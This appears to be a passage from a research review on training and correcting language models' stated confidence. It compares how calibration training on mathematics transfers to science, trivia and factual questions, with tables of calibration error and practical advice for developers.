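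Accuracy also fell, so another possible explanation is that the training damaged the model's ability to answer without lowering its confidence to match. This may have happened with the trivia training in Steyvers and colleagues' study. For both models, that training left more error on mathematics than any other transfer between datasets did, and it greatly reduced GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy.

*Confidence is Not Universal* also reports that ordinary fine-tuning transferred between the families again once the researchers separated uncertainty about reasoning from uncertainty about where the evidence is. This counts against a single undivided scale of confidence, but tasks could still share some components. A model that has learned to judge its reasoning can use that skill on any task that involves reasoning, including those that also require a search. The result would also fit a general tendency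 to be overconfident about both reasoning and the location of evidence.

### From mathematics to factual questions

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics alone, then tested them on other subjects. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, had two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimated its chance of solving the problem. After answering, it gave the probability that this particular answer was right. The target t for the earlier estimate was the share of all attempts at the problem that succeeded. For the later one, it was 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each figure p earned a reward of

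1 − (p − t)²

and right answers earned a further reward. Without that, a model could score well by giving wrong answers with no confidence.

The training set contained 30,000 mathematics problems. The researchers tested the models on new mathematics problems, graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). The table shows ECE for the confidence the models stated after answering.

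| Test questions | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| Trivia | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| Difficult facts | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

Training on mathematics greatly reduced calibration error on every set. This doesn't contradict *Confidence is Not Universal*, because the clearest failure of transfer in that paper is from retrieval and copying to reasoning. Recalling a fact from memory is also a different task from finding it in a text.

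On graduate-level science, the smaller model became less confident but no better at spotting its errors, as its AUC hardly changed (0.584 before training and 0.585 after). The larger model did get better at spotting its errors, and its AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on science and from 0.60 to 0.86 on trivia. Both models remained very overconfident on the difficult facts. The smaller one was right on 5% of them but stated about 35% confidence on average.

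### A level of confidence that moves everywhere

Finlay and colleagues also trained the models in other ways for comparison. One version of the training rewarded only right answers, and another asked for a confidence figure only before the reasoning. The next table shows the 30B model's approximate average confidence, calculated from its accuracy and ECE by assuming that it was either consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident on each set.

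| Test questions | Before training | Reward for right answers only | Confidence stated only before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89% | 99% | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 79% | 100% | 80% |
| Trivia | 82% | 99% | 80% |
| Difficult facts | 92% | 99% | 80% |

When the researchers rewarded the model only for right answers to mathematics problems, it became almost certain of all its answers, including those to the difficult factual questions, of which it got 5% right. Overconfidence therefore spread from the trained task to the others. In the other version, the model stated about 80% confidence on every subject. This was close to its 83% accuracy in mathematics, where its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023 was among the best in the study. On the difficult factual questions, the same level of confidence gave an ECE of 0.756.

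These results suggest that a model's overall confidence behaves much like a single setting, which training on one task can raise or lower for all tasks. This is the part of overconfidence that best fits reading 4. But one level of confidence can't suit tasks on which the model's accuracy differs, so the model also has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

### Why confidence stays high during training

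Training that rewards calibration can still leave a model stating the same few high confidence figures. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They found that, before reinforcement learning, three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies. The training can reward only the figures a model states, so the model has little chance to learn when a low figure would be right.

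In a simplified version of the training, the push towards stating a particular confidence value i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is how often the model states that value, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward for all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99% of its attempts and 30% in the rest. With a penalty equal to the squared error, the average reward is −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%. The lower figure is much better, but the push towards it is only 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model already stated it half the time, the push would be about 0.105, or 25 times as strong.

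Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt was halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the attempt's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 60% of attempts succeeded, a right answer got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They used equal numbers of examples for every target value so that training covered the whole scale. They trained the model to reproduce the reasoning only from right answers.

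They tested the extra stage with Qwen3 8B and five existing confidence-training methods, with all training on mathematics. The table gives average ECE on eight mathematics sets and eight others, which mostly test factual knowledge and reading.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Five methods of confidence training | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
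| The same methods after the extra stage | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.19 |

Without the extra stage, four of the five methods reduced the error in other subjects and the fifth did not. All five did better with it. Used alone, the extra stage lowered the AUC in other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, although it reduced ECE to 0.25. It taught the model to use lower confidence figures, but the model still needed reinforcement learning to learn where to use them.

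### A separate network for confidence

Another approach is to train a separate network to estimate confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained Qwen3 8B to solve mathematics problems and trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether each answer was right. They then tested this network on five sets of factual questions. The table compares the network's ECE with that of RLCR and DCPO, which train the model itself to state its confidence.

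| Source of the confidence figure | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the untrained model | 0.508 | 0.638 |
| Stated after RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 |
| Stated after DCPO | 0.139 | 0.483 |
| Separate network, trained after the model | 0.120 | 0.176 |
| Separate network, trained alongside the model | 0.103 | 0.104 |

The methods perform similarly on mathematics but very differently on factual questions, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have had little reason to prefer the separate network. Its success shows that a signal learned from mathematics can be useful for factual questions, which is more encouraging than most of the earlier results with probes. Still, its discrimination declined, with AUC falling from 0.90 on mathematics to 0.73 on factual questions in the version that discriminated best. Asking the model each question ten times and measuring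 agreement among its answers did slightly better on the factual questions, at 0.74, without any confidence training.

The error also varied between question sets, although it was low on average. The network's average confidence was about right on questions from SQuAD and ComplexWebQuestions but 13 points too low on WebQuestions, where the model was right 57% of the time.

The network needs access to the model's internal activity, which outside users of commercial chatbots don't have. It also leaves the model's replies unchanged unless the developer uses its figure to add a warning or withhold an answer.

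### What to train once and what to correct for each task

A developer can reasonably train some calibration skills once rather than separately for each task. Models can learn to use the full range of confidence figures and to lower their confidence when repeated attempts would give different answers, and at least part of this carries over to new subjects. The training should cover several subjects and more than one kind of judgement. It should also keep rewarding accurate confidence while the model learns to solve problems, because rewarding only right answers can make the model more overconfident on other tasks.

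A model's level of confidence usually needs a separate correction for each task. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections to the confidence of a Llama and a Qwen model on two sets of mathematics problems. Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on a harder set, GSMHard, but those fitted on GSMHard generally made it worse on GSM8K. This is probably because a correction for hard problems lowers confidence too far on easy ones. Applying Qwen's correction to Llama also had mixed results, improving calibration on GSMHard but making it much worse on GSM8K.

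Even leading models should be tested for overconfidence on more than one task. *BAS* (2026) found that they had almost no calibration error on multiple-choice medical questions but could be severely overconfident on harder tasks, such as those requiring specific facts they didn't know.

A developer can correct overconfidence on the new task without retraining the model, by adjusting its confidence figures to match its results on a few hundred graded questions from that task. About 250 questions are enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within five points, though estimates for individual confidence levels will be rougher. The adjustment changes the overall level of confidence but does little to help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model's confidence doesn't do that, the developer needs a different signal, such as agreement between repeated answers.

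Before relying on a correction on other tasks, developers should test it on at least one easy set and one hard set, and on a task from a different family. They should compare accuracy, signed overconfidence and AUC before and after the correction. The easy set matters most when the correction works by lowering confidence, as it did for the misconception questions. Remedies that only change the prompt, such as presenting an answer as the user's or asking for confidence before the model answers, need the same tests.

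A test on the trained task can't replace these checks. In one experiment, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that the estimate before reasoning had to match a single result and the estimate after reasoning had to match the overall success rate. The swap barely changed the 7B model's ECE on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028), but on the difficult facts its ECE was 0.529 with the swapped targets and 0.296 with the original ones.

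Developers should also check whether the model's behaviour has changed. These experiments measured confidence figures, usually on questions the model had to answer. They don't show that a model trained to state 40% instead of 90% will also hedge or abstain more often when nobody asks for a figure. Steyvers and colleagues list abstention among the abilities future studies should test.

None of these studies trained or tested models on citation lists or research directions. The same methods could work for citation lists with few changes. A developer could ask the model for a list several times, check each reference against a bibliographic database, and train the model to give each one a confidence that matches the result. It is easy to automate checking that a paper exists, but confirming that it is related to the seed paper requires complete citation records. Training on titles and DOIs and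 then testing on citation lists would directly test reading 4 for two of the three tasks in *GIScholarBench*.

Research directions are harder because no database records whether an idea is good. A developer could train the model on the coverage estimate described earlier, using older seed papers. But the later papers may have been in the model's original training data, so it could learn to recall what happened instead of judging how much its list leaves out.
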